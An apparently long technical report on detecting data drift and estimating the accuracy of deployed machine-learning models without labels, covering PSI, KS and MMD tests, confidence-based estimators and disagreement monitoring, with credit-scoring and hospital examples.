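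MMD can miss a change that affects only one feature. Singh raised people's ages in the current data by up to 20 years and left the other features unchanged. MMD with its default settings hardly ever raised an alarm, whereas the KS test raised one on up to 90% of the days with drift.

A third method is to train a second model, called a domain classifier, to distinguish old cases from new ones. Rabanser and colleagues train the classifier on half of the cases and test it on the rest. If the two windows have the same distribution, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 test cases, half of them new, an accuracy above about 53% would be hard to explain by chance. An engineer can then look at the cases that the classifier rated most likely to be new, which often help to show what changed. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest getting true labels for those cases and checking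 the original model on them, because the classifier does not measure whether a change is harmful.

The more of these tests a team runs, the more false alarms it gets. A lender that tests 14 independent features at the 5% level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the overall chance to about 5% but makes real changes harder to detect.

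With large samples, even a single test can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers in each sample, where the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%. Under a KS test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance alone is only 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, but the PSI is only about 0.0001. A South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 new applicants a month, and its provisions department may rescore millions of existing customers. At that scale, a significant result is almost guaranteed, so one can infer very little about the model from it.

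### What feature drift and score drift can establish

A large, reliable change in a feature shows that the recorded inputs differ from those in the reference window. The change can come from a broken feed or a new population, and the two can look the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls when people lose interest, but also when the software fails to match listening records to accounts and fills the gaps with zeros. In the first case more subscribers are likely to leave, but in the second their behaviour has not changed.

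Leest and colleagues tested how much this matters for estimates of the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. One common method reweights old labelled cases so that their features match the new data. When listening had really fallen, the method's estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When the matching had failed, it was off by 0.16, a larger error than the 0.09 from assuming that performance had not changed. So engineers should find out why a feature has drifted before they use the drift to estimate accuracy.

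A similar confusion can arise in credit. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign. Each check adds an enquiry to the file, so a scorecard that treats recent enquiries as a warning sign rates people as riskier. An alarm on that feature would correctly detect the change, but it would be a mistake to conclude that borrowers had become less reliable.

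The size of the drift is also a poor guide to its effect. Leest and colleagues point out that a model may still perform well when a whole group of columns is missing but perform badly when one important feature is slightly out of date.

Score drift shows that the model's outputs have changed. Changes in features that the model ignores don't affect it, so it is more closely related to the lender's decisions than input drift is. If the share of applicants below the approval threshold changes, the approval rate changes too, whatever the cause.

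Scores can also hide changes in the inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two features that drift at the same time, one raising predicted risk and the other lowering it. For example, the lender's applicants might come to have higher incomes but also larger debts. The average score might hardly move, and an analyst who watched only that average would wrongly conclude that the population was stable. The model may be much less accurate for such applicants if few people in its training data had both high incomes and large debts. Feature monitoring would detect both changes, but neither feature monitoring nor score monitoring would detect concept shift that leaves the features unchanged.

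In a controlled experiment, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing their brightness, and gave them to two diagnostic models. They ran one MMD test on the models' internal representations of the images and another on the models' outputs. The first test raised an alarm in 97% of the combinations of model and alteration, and the second in 52%.

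The researchers then changed the models' internal representations only in ways that have no effect on the final layer's output. Every output stayed the same to within rounding error. The test on the representations raised an alarm all six times, while the test on the outputs never did. The alarms reflected a real change, but it could not have affected any diagnosis.

However, while changes in the average predicted probability best predicted a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), the MMD test on the internal representations was better at predicting a loss of ranking ability. The alterations improved calibration in 22 of the 60 combinations. Both models fell below the study's minimum standard on the unaltered images, but the main result held for two other models that met the standard set for them. The experiment is good evidence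 that detectable drift and harm can occur separately, but because the alterations were artificial, it cannot show how often this happens in a hospital.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replays sessions in which two older language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, start receiving the dialogue so far instead of a fresh prompt. Accuracy fell, but the output signal, automatic measures of reply quality, rose because the replies became more alike and were still coherent. An alarm for falling quality would not have gone off, and an alarm for any change would have alerted the engineer to what looked like an improvement.

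### Choosing the reference window

A fixed reference window uses the same past data for every comparison, while a rolling window moves forward with time. Suppose 20% of the lender's applicants are under 25, and the share rises by one percentage point a month for two years, to 44%. The lender calculates a PSI with two bands, under 25 and everyone else.

The PSI against the fixed reference passes 0.1 in month 14 and 0.25 in month 23, and ends at about 0.27. When each month is compared with the month before, the PSI stays below 0.001, which is less than chance alone would produce with 1,000 applicants a month. The rolling comparison therefore misses a change that has more than doubled the share of young applicants.

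If the reference stays fixed and the share stays at 44%, the PSI stays at 0.27 and the alarm goes off every month, although nothing new is happening. Staff are likely to start ignoring it. If a fault in the application form then made some young applicants look older, the recorded share might fall to 40% and the PSI would drop to about 0.20, so the new fault would look like a return to normal.

A rolling reference can also raise an alarm when conditions return to normal. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared two 30-day periods of chest X-rays with 30 days between them, moving both periods forward together. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and later the end of the first wave, both with a delay. By the end of the wave, pandemic images had become part of the reference.

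Using both a rolling and a fixed window solves part of the problem, since the rolling one finds sudden changes and the fixed one finds slow ones. For the fixed reference, Leest and colleagues use either held-out test data or an earlier period when the model performed acceptably. For the lender's committee in December 2026, a sensible choice is the most recent period with complete labels, which ends in June 2025. The PSI then measures how much the applicant population has changed since the last period for which the lender could fully check the model. If the lender retrains the model or changes its scoring scale, it needs a new reference for the scores but should keep the old one for the features.

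### Small groups in a stable total

An overall PSI can be low even when a small group's scores have changed completely. Suppose 5% of the lender's applicants are seasonal workers, and all of them used to be in the safest band. A change in the way an employer reports wages makes their incomes look tiny, and the model moves them all to the riskiest band. The safest band shrinks from 20% to 15% and the riskiest grows from 20% to 25%. The overall PSI is:

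(−0.05) × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.026

This PSI is well below 0.1, although the lender may now be rejecting every one of these applicants. The group would have to make up nearly 10% of all applicants for the PSI to reach 0.1, and about 14% for it to reach 0.25.

*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can hide drift in vulnerable groups, and recommends monitoring groups separately. But a group that makes up 5% of 1,000 monthly applicants has only 50 people, and a ten-band PSI is mostly noise at that size. Potgieter and colleagues found that with five equal bands and 50 cases, the PSI crossed 0.25 by chance in about 2% of trials. The lender could therefore use fewer bands for a group of this size, or combine several months of data and accept a slower warning. Monitoring more groups also produces more false alarms.

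Separate monitoring is possible only for groups that the data identify. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the characteristics that define the important groups are often unmeasured or unknown. Its example is an eye-disease model that developers test on images from many hospitals but doctors use mostly in hospitals with poorer cameras. Without a record of the camera type, nobody can calculate a separate figure for those hospitals.

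The tests are not equally sensitive to every group either. Kore and colleagues added extra patients of one type to samples of 4,000 X-rays. Their most sensitive test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected extra patients over 65 only when the addition reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. With samples of 500, the test missed even the largest increase in the share of men that they tried. A monitoring report of "no drift" should therefore include the smallest change in each main group that the test could have detected.

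### Drift and performance in real deployments

Several teams later compared drift in real data with changes in the model's performance. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) studied three models that forecast retail sales. The models predicted average daily sales over seven days, so the team could check each forecast a week later. During March 2022, the team compared the features and forecasts with the training data.

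Every KS test was highly significant, but the forecast errors stayed stable. The samples were so large that tiny gaps counted as significant. With 332,000 cases in each window, a gap of about 0.003 was enough, and with 13.5 million, about 0.0005 was enough. On 20 March one model's forecasts had a gap of 0.065, which chance could not plausibly explain, yet the model was performing as well as before. Eck and colleagues had hoped to find a drift measure that would give early warning of a decline in performance. But they had less than a month of data for each model, and no model declined in that time. Their study is strong evidence that significant drift can be harmless, but it cannot show whether drift would have warned of a real failure.

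Kore and colleagues studied a longer record and a much larger disturbance, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 kinds of abnormality. Their drift test, which combined the images with the model's outputs, detected the change at that point, while the model's AUROC (the usual measure of ranking ability) remained stable.

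The stable AUROC does not prove the drift was harmless. It was an average over 14 abnormalities, and the study's artificial shifts showed that figures for individual abnormalities can change while the average barely does. The labels also came from software that searched radiologists' reports for the same 14 abnormalities. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the stable average does not show how well the model performed on patients with the disease.

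*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, found more drift that came with real losses in performance. It used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Its model predicts every day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The study measured score drift by applying MMD to the model's outputs, then checked the model's performance against recorded deaths.

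Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, with no detectable drift in the scores. At another hospital, the scores drifted when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The model's AUROC then fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It also fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. A hospital that monitored only for new equipment would have investigated the new troponin test but missed the changes in ordering.

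The length of the window can determine whether drift is detected. Subasri and colleagues found no drift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, but with 14-day windows they found it in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A bank that calculates its PSI once a quarter could similarly miss a short disturbance because it is averaged with the rest of the quarter's data.

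In this study, the drift the test detected usually came with worse performance, unlike in the sales forecasts. One likely reason is that the team tested scores instead of inputs and used far smaller samples. Another is that it chose situations it already suspected could be harmful, such as moving a model between different types of hospital. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often an alarm in an ordinary month means that the model has got worse.

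Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the model after drift alarms during the pandemic raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUROC must have been 0.56 or less, at best slightly better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with its AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the study's diagnosis groups. A hospital should not expect such a large gain every time it retrains a model after its scores drift.

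## Uncertainty, and accuracy estimated from confidence

A drift test can show the lender's committee that the applicants or the scores have changed, but not how often the model is now wrong. The scores themselves contain some information about the error rate. A prediction of repayment is probably right for an applicant with a score of 0.04, but as likely to be wrong as right for one with a score of 0.50.

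Some engineers track whether the average uncertainty of a model's scores rises, which is another form of drift monitoring. Others use the scores to estimate the model's current accuracy, precision or recall. A committee can compare such an estimate directly with its own limits, but the estimate is reliable only if the model is well calibrated on the cases it is scoring now.

### Watching uncertainty

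Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible outcomes:

entropy = −(sum over all outcomes of P(outcome) × log₂ P(outcome))

With two outcomes, the entropy is 0 bits when one has a probability of 100%. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has a probability of 50%. A score of 0.04 has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, and a score of 0.20 has about 0.72 bits. A simpler measure is maximum confidence, the probability of the most likely outcome, which is 0.96 for a score of 0.04 and 0.80 for a score of 0.20.

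Maximum confidence and entropy rank cases by uncertainty in the same order when there are two outcomes, but their rankings can differ when there are three or more. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same maximum confidence as probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, but the first set has an entropy of 1 bit and the second has 1.5 bits.

Average entropy can rise when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose an advertising campaign attracts applicants whose true risk of default is 20%, and the model gives them scores of 0.20. The entropy of these predictions is three times that for applicants with a 4% risk, and a prediction of repayment is right for 80% of them instead of 96%. Yet every probability is correct, and the lender can still use the scores to set limits or refuse cards.

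The usual level of entropy also varies between models. CLIP, for example, is a general-purpose model that matches images with text. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's raw outputs assign nearly equal probabilities to all labels even when the top answer is right. A team should therefore compare each model's entropy with that model's own reference window rather than apply one limit to all its models.

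### From scores to an accuracy figure

Suppose a calibrated model predicts "yes" for any score of 0.5 or more and "no" otherwise. At a score of 0.9, the answer "yes" is right with probability 0.9. At a score of 0.3, the answer "no" is right with probability 0.7. In general, a prediction from score p is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and the expected accuracy is the average of this probability over all cases.

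The table applies this to four cases, then supposes that the true probabilities change while the features, and so the scores, stay the same:

| Score | Prediction | Chance of being right if calibrated | True probability after the change | Real chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
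| Average | | 0.825 | | 0.575 |

The expected accuracy falls from 82.5% to 57.5%, but the estimated accuracy stays at 82.5% and the average entropy doesn't change, because both depend only on the scores. This is concept shift, and neither measure can detect it here.

Engineers call this simplest estimator average confidence, and it estimates only accuracy. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to any measure that depends on the confusion matrix, the table that counts a model's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. They call this confidence-based performance estimation. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) had already described the method as part of NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, and used it to estimate F1 scores without labels. Two of the 2025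 paper's four authors work for NannyML.

The method estimates the confusion matrix from four sums:

- true positives: the scores of all the marked cases, added up
- false positives: 1 minus the score, added up over the marked cases
- false negatives: the scores of all the unmarked cases, added up
- true negatives: 1 minus the score, added up over the unmarked cases

For the four cases in the table, the expected counts are 1.7 true positives, 0.3 false positives, 0.4 false negatives and 1.6 true negatives. The estimated precision is 1.7 ÷ 2, or 85%, and the estimated recall is 1.7 ÷ 2.1, or about 81%. The recall figure is an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages. The exact expected recall for these cases is about 84%. The gap shrinks quickly as the sample grows, and in simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues it averaged less than 0.1 percentage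 points with 100 cases.

The lender can use the sums with any cut-off, but the max(p, 1 − p) rule works only at 0.5. In the earlier example, the lender marked 80 of its 1,000 accounts as likely defaults. If the scores of those 80 add up to 30 and the scores of the other 920 add up to 20, the estimated precision is 37.5%, the recall 60% and the accuracy 93%. The lender got the same figures from the final labels, but it could have calculated these estimates on the day it opened the accounts.

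Suppose rents rise steeply, and 45 of the marked borrowers and 40 of the others default. Precision becomes 56%, recall 53% and accuracy 92.5%, but the estimates of all three do not change. Even the true accuracy changes by only half a percentage point, although missed defaults have doubled. A committee that wants an estimate from its model should therefore ask for the expected number of missed defaults as well as the accuracy.

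Kivimäki and colleagues' method also gives a range for each estimate. If 20 missed defaults are expected among 920 accounts, chance alone would usually produce between about 12 and 28. In their simulations, the 95% ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time or slightly more. But they generated the simulated outcomes from the scores, so the scores were calibrated by construction. The ranges account only for chance, not for the possibility that the scores are wrong.

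*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a condition under which a safety classifier's accuracy can be estimated from confidence scores. A small second model, called a probe, estimates the probability that each of the classifier's verdicts is correct. If the probe is calibrated to current traffic, its average score for each type of verdict equals the share of those verdicts that are correct. Calibration on last year's traffic is not enough for the proof.

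### Average thresholded confidence

Another method counts cases with low confidence instead of averaging confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call it average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has four steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on old labelled cases that it did not train on.
2. Calculate the confidence of each prediction, using maximum confidence or negative entropy.
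3. Find the threshold at which the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate.
4. Estimate the current error rate as the share of new cases below the same threshold.

For example, suppose a model got 100 of 1,000 old cases wrong, and 100 of those 1,000 cases have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If 150 of the next 1,000 cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 15%. The method matches only the number of errors, so the 100 old cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong.

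ATC requires a stable relation between confidence and error, so that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy, but the confidence values don't have to be correct probabilities. In the four-case example, ATC would also miss the change, because every score stays on the same side of any threshold.

The results were a clear advance in 2022. Garg and colleagues tested the method mainly on images and measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. After recalibrating the model on old data, they found that the entropy version of ATC was off by 0.8 percentage points on new collections of everyday photographs, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points.

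ATC did much worse on unfamiliar subgroups. The researchers trained models to recognise broad categories from some subtypes, then tested them on other subtypes. A comparable case would be a lender's model that learned about self-employed borrowers from shopkeepers and then received applications from musicians. In one test on object categories, ATC's accuracy estimate was off by 18 points, and the estimate from average confidence was off by 30. Garg and colleagues also constructed a simple case where ATC overestimates accuracy because a reliable feature takes a narrower range of values than before.

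### How large the errors are now

To judge these methods, one needs to know how far a model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, one divides the cases into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of cases in its band (*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, 2026).

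The same calculation works for predicted and observed default rates. Suppose a lender predicts an average default risk of 2% for 900 accounts, of which 3% default, and 30% for another 100, of which 25% default. The calibration error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4 percentage points, and the lender needs the labels to calculate it.

For data in tables, which is what a lender has, the most informative recent test is by Kivimäki and colleagues. They trained a model on each of eight datasets, from areas such as health, income and education. They then estimated its performance on samples of 500 cases, repeating this 1,000 times for cases like the training data and 1,000 times for cases from a different population. On familiar cases, the average error in estimated accuracy was below half a point for all eight. The table gives some of the results for the changed populations, in percent or percentage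 points:

| Dataset | True accuracy | Calibration error | Error in estimated accuracy | Error in estimated precision | Error in estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 96.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Food Stamps | 82.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Diabetes | 83.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Hypertension | 60.4 | 14.8 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| ASSISTments | 58.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 |

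The ASSISTments model's accuracy fell from 94% to 59%. Average confidence can't be below 50% for a model with two outcomes, so the accuracy estimated from it must have been about 90%, which missed almost all of the fall.

The Unemployment data are the closest match for the lender, because only about 5% of cases are positive. The average errors are tiny, but estimates from single samples are much less reliable. Two standard deviations came to 0.9 points for accuracy, 12 for precision and 15 for recall. A sample of 500 contains only about 26 positive cases, so a lender that opens 1,000 cards a month should probably combine several months before it reports an estimated recall.

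A single accurate estimate can also be a coincidence. For Hypertension, the estimated F1 score was off by less than 0.1 points, but only because the method underestimated precision and overestimated recall, and the two errors offset each other.

If a model always gives the same prediction for the same score, the error in its estimated accuracy cannot exceed its calibration error, because the gaps between confidence and accuracy at different scores can partly cancel but cannot add up to more than the sum of their sizes. All 16 average results are consistent with this limit. A committee would therefore most like to know the calibration error, but the lender cannot measure it during the blind period.

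In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring (Abstract Reprint)*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) compared average confidence with several more complicated estimators on artificial data under covariate shift. Average confidence performed best in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

Image benchmarks show the same instability. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared estimators on 18 combinations of dataset and shift. The mean error was 12.3 points for average confidence, 8.5 for ATC, 6.7 for the best older method and 6.5 for their own method, FRAP, which was the most accurate on six of the 18. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by only 2 points and ATC by 10, whereas in Garg and colleagues' earlier test on digits, ATC was off by about 2 and average confidence by 15. The studies used different networks, and the newer one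 included models at several stages of training. A published average is therefore a poor guide to how an estimator will perform on a particular bank's model.

FRAP mixes the monitored model's probabilities with those of CLIP, after rescaling CLIP's to a similar level of confidence. It then counts the cases where the monitored model's answer fits the mixture worse than a threshold set on old labelled data. The method assumes covariate shift and needs an outside model suited to the subject. With random numbers in place of CLIP's output, FRAP's average error rose to 8.1 points, little better than ATC's. A lender has no obvious equivalent of CLIP for application forms.

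Errors of this size would matter a great deal in credit. If a model were 93% accurate and the estimate were off by 6.5 points, the estimate would be 86.5% or 99.5%. In the lender's example, a model that marks nobody is 95% accurate, so the committee could not tell from such an estimate whether its own model was more accurate than that.

Accuracy is the easiest performance measure to estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested a tool called MOVAL on classification and on outlining organs or lesions in medical scans. MOVAL calibrates each predicted class separately because a single correction for all classes can leave a model overconfident about common outcomes and underconfident about rare ones.

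On three classification tasks, including one on skin lesions photographed at other institutions, the best existing method estimated accuracy with an average error of 4.9 points. A combination of methods in MOVAL reduced this to 3.1, but its estimates were off by 15 points for F1, 16 for recall and 24 for precision. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend treating estimated precision as only a rough guide when positive cases are very rare or their share has changed. Loan defaults and card fraud can meet both conditions.

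MOVAL applies the old calibration settings to new data unchanged, which its developers call "an assumption, not a guarantee". They designed it for changes in equipment, such as a new scanner, that mostly preserve the relation between image and diagnosis. They say it works best when the old and new patients are similar and doctors label both groups in the same way. A bank that has started lending to a new kind of customer does not meet the first condition.

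When a population changes slowly, an estimator can track the change one period at a time. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a labelled set of cases. It matches the cases in each period to similar cases in the previous period, so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible, and passes the labels along. After many periods, every current case has a set of probable labels, which the method compares with the model's predictions to estimate its accuracy. The method assumes that similar cases in neighbouring periods have similar outcomes.

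In a test where handwritten digits gradually turned upside down over 20 steps, this method was off by 10 points on average, compared with 48 for ATC and 49 for average confidence. On photographs with seven kinds of gradual alteration, it was only slightly better than ATC, with errors of 5.4 and 6.6 points. On one of the artificial datasets, its error was about 30 points. Matching is useful when change is gradual, but it can still assign the wrong labels over many steps.

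*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the model itself is new. In its example, a company wants to use a newly released language model to turn employees' questions into database queries but has no examples with correct answers. Pham, Huynh and colleagues train an estimator on many reference models with known accuracy, then apply it to the new one. The method assumes that the new model loses accuracy in the same ways as the reference models, which is less certain the more its design differs from theirs.

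### Confident error

A confident error is a wrong prediction that a model makes with high confidence. Such errors can become more common on unfamiliar inputs, because many models extend the patterns in their training data far beyond the range of that data.

Suppose a simple credit model learned from people who earn between $20,000 and $100,000:

log-odds of default = −1 − 0.03 × (income in thousands of dollars)

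For an applicant earning $100,000, the predicted risk is about 1.8%. If a faulty feed triples everyone's recorded income, the same applicant appears to earn $300,000, and the predicted risk falls to about 0.005%. The maximum confidence rises from 98.2% to 99.995%, although the training data included no one with such an income and the applicant's real risk has not changed.

The fault lowers average entropy, so any alarm for rising uncertainty would miss it. Average confidence is a worse indicator, because the accuracy estimated from it rises. An alarm for change in either direction would detect the fall in entropy.

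Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift because it doesn't account for a mismatch between how often a model predicts each outcome and how often that outcome occurs. If a radar detector reports a target in 30% of the places it checks and only 10% contain one, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong, however high its confidence.

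Zang and colleagues' remedy is to compare the detector's probabilities with the share of each outcome in the training data. That helps if the shares have stayed the same. But if the share of borrowers who default rises from 3% to 6%, the comparison would show a loss of performance even for a model that correctly predicted the rise.

In a study of American high-school yearbooks, Koebler and colleagues found that none of the confidence-based estimates followed a real fall in a model's accuracy, though the matching method did. They trained the model to classify students as male or female from portraits taken between 1930 and 1934, then tested it on portraits up to 2013. Its accuracy was nearly constant until 1966, then fell sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996. They think accuracy probably fell because many male students around 1980 wore their hair much as female students had around 1930.

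Falling uncertainty alone therefore does not show that a model is working well. If the average entropy of its model's predictions has dropped, a lender should check the inputs for the applicants with the most extreme scores, since a broken data feed or an unfamiliar kind of file may be responsible.

### Whether the estimates are circular

A sceptic could object that these estimators are circular. Their estimates are right if the scores are calibrated on current cases, but the lender can confirm calibration only with labels from those cases, and with those labels it could count the model's errors directly.

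The objection is correct when a committee concludes from an estimated accuracy of 93% that the model must still be well calibrated, because the estimate already assumes good calibration. In the four-case example, the estimate stayed at 82.5% when the outcomes changed.

Some loss of calibration comes from a change in the mix of cases, and a lender can correct for that without new labels. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.10 to some established workers, 6% of whom default, and to some students, 14% of whom default. If the groups are equal in size, 10% default overall and the score is calibrated. If students come to make up 80% of these applicants, the expected default rate rises to 12.4% (0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 6%). The lender can calculate this from old labels and the new mix of applicants, then read the score of 0.10 as 12.4%.

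*Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) presents a method that adapts calibration to the new data in this situation. The mix of applicants is new information, so the correction is not circular. However, it assumes covariate shift and needs enough students among the old labelled cases. If the mix has changed only because a feed is broken, the correction can make the estimate worse, as Leest and colleagues found with their music-streaming data.

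Recalibration also limits the error in estimated accuracy, which cannot exceed the calibration error that remains. The lender can estimate that remaining error by recalibrating as if the labels for older cards had not arrived, then checking the result against the real labels. If the remaining error was under two points in every past period tested, two points is a reasonable working figure for changes like those in the past. An unprecedented rise in rents could cause a larger error, and Garg and colleagues prove that no method can limit the error for every kind of shift.

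Gradual change also limits the error. Koebler and colleagues show that the error of their matching method is at most a sum over all periods. Each period adds the distance the cases moved multiplied by how quickly outcomes can vary between similar cases. If each month adds at most half a percentage point, the error after the lender's 18-month blind period is at most nine points. This limit is guaranteed, but it is too wide to be useful for a model whose accuracy is normally 93%.

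The smoothness assumption is also stronger than the word "gradual" suggests. Two applicants with identical files in neighbouring months are at zero distance, so under the assumption they have the same risk of default. If rising rents make applicants with the same file slightly riskier each month, the assumption fails, however slowly rents rise. Koebler and colleagues offer a way to check the assumption, and on the yearbook portraits their estimated limit correlated at 0.56 with the method's actual error. But the check compares similar portraits with different labels from successive periods, so a lender could not run it until it had its own labels.

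## Disagreement between models, staff reactions and early outcomes

Entropy and estimated accuracy both come from the deployed model's own scores, so any errors in those scores carry over into the monitoring. A lender can also compare the model with a second one, watch how underwriters and customers react to its decisions, study the earliest outcomes, or find a temporary substitute for the missing labels. All of these methods use information from outside the deployed model, but only some provide information about who is repaying.

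### Disagreement between models

A challenger is a second model that scores the same applicants without deciding anything. When the two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions for an applicant, exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the disagreement rate:

error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ share of cases where A and B disagree

If disagreement rises from 6% to 14%, at least one model must be wrong about 7% or more of the applicants. Low disagreement doesn't show that the models make few errors, because both can be wrong about the same person.

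Solozobov expects fewer false alarms from disagreement than from single-model indicators, since a change that doesn't affect the decisions doesn't make the models disagree. The comparison is almost immediate, but a second production model is expensive, and retraining it takes weeks to months. A challenger trained on the same biased data will tend to repeat the same mistakes. If the lender retrains neither model, both will keep giving the same answers to the same applications, even when more of those applicants start to default.

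D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, does without a separate challenger. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed it to raise an alarm only when a change in the data harms the model. It works in three stages:

1. Train. The team trains a neural network whose last layer gives a range of possible outputs for each case. The average over that range is the deployed model's prediction.
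2. Calibrate. The software takes a batch of old cases that the model did not train on and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the ranges. It records the highest disagreement rate between any of these sets and the deployed model, then repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. Deploy. The software does the same with a batch of new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, for example, 95% of the old figures.

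Suppose the highest disagreement between models is at most 12% in 95 of every 100 old batches. A new batch with 17% would set off the alarm. The reasoning is that old data rule out most alternative models where cases are plentiful, but not where they are scarce. If the new cases are of a kind that was rare in the old data, models that fit the old data equally well can contradict each other.

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of the method, which searches all models of a given type that did well on the old data. If no alternative disagrees more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level, such as 5%, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest disagreement rises, the method detects the change with high probability, given enough new cases.

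The detection guarantee is weaker for less accurate models, because it is certain to apply only when some alternative's disagreement has risen by more than twice the deployed model's error rate. For a model that is wrong 7% of the time, that is a rise of more than 14 percentage points. When the highest disagreement doesn't rise, the chance of an alarm stays close to the false-alarm rate, even if the change is harmful.

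The theory also assumes that the features fully determine the outcome, by a rule that stays the same after deployment. This excludes both concept shift and chance, so two borrowers with identical files would have to have the same outcome.

Under these assumptions, a loss of accuracy increases disagreement, because the true rule is one of the alternatives and disagrees with the model exactly where the model is wrong. The proof of the converse, that increased disagreement implies a loss of accuracy, has a gap. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreement between two models is an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than that distance, and the condition never holds once the data have changed. A D3M alarm therefore means that the old data are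 no longer enough to establish how accurate the model is, but its accuracy may not have fallen.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. They first trained the model on earlier admissions and tested it on admissions from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods tested. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance dropped sharply, and every method detected the change.

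D3M's advantage was therefore that it did not raise alarms when the model was working, which would help with alarm fatigue. The age test was too easy to show differences between the methods. The half-year periods may also have hidden short disturbances, such as the first pandemic wave.

D3M was erratic on small batches. On a heart-disease dataset with a harmful shift, it detected the shift in 38% of trials with 10 patients, 25% with 20, 69% with 50 and 99% with 200. The researchers had also chosen D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the same harmful shifts it was tested on. A hospital that installs D3M before any harmful shift has occurred cannot tune it this way, so its detection rates will probably be lower.

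Because D3M draws its alternative predictions from the deployed model's outputs, it finds few disagreements when the model is very confident. For example, if a faulty data feed triples everyone's recorded income and the model becomes more confident that they will repay, D3M may not raise an alert.

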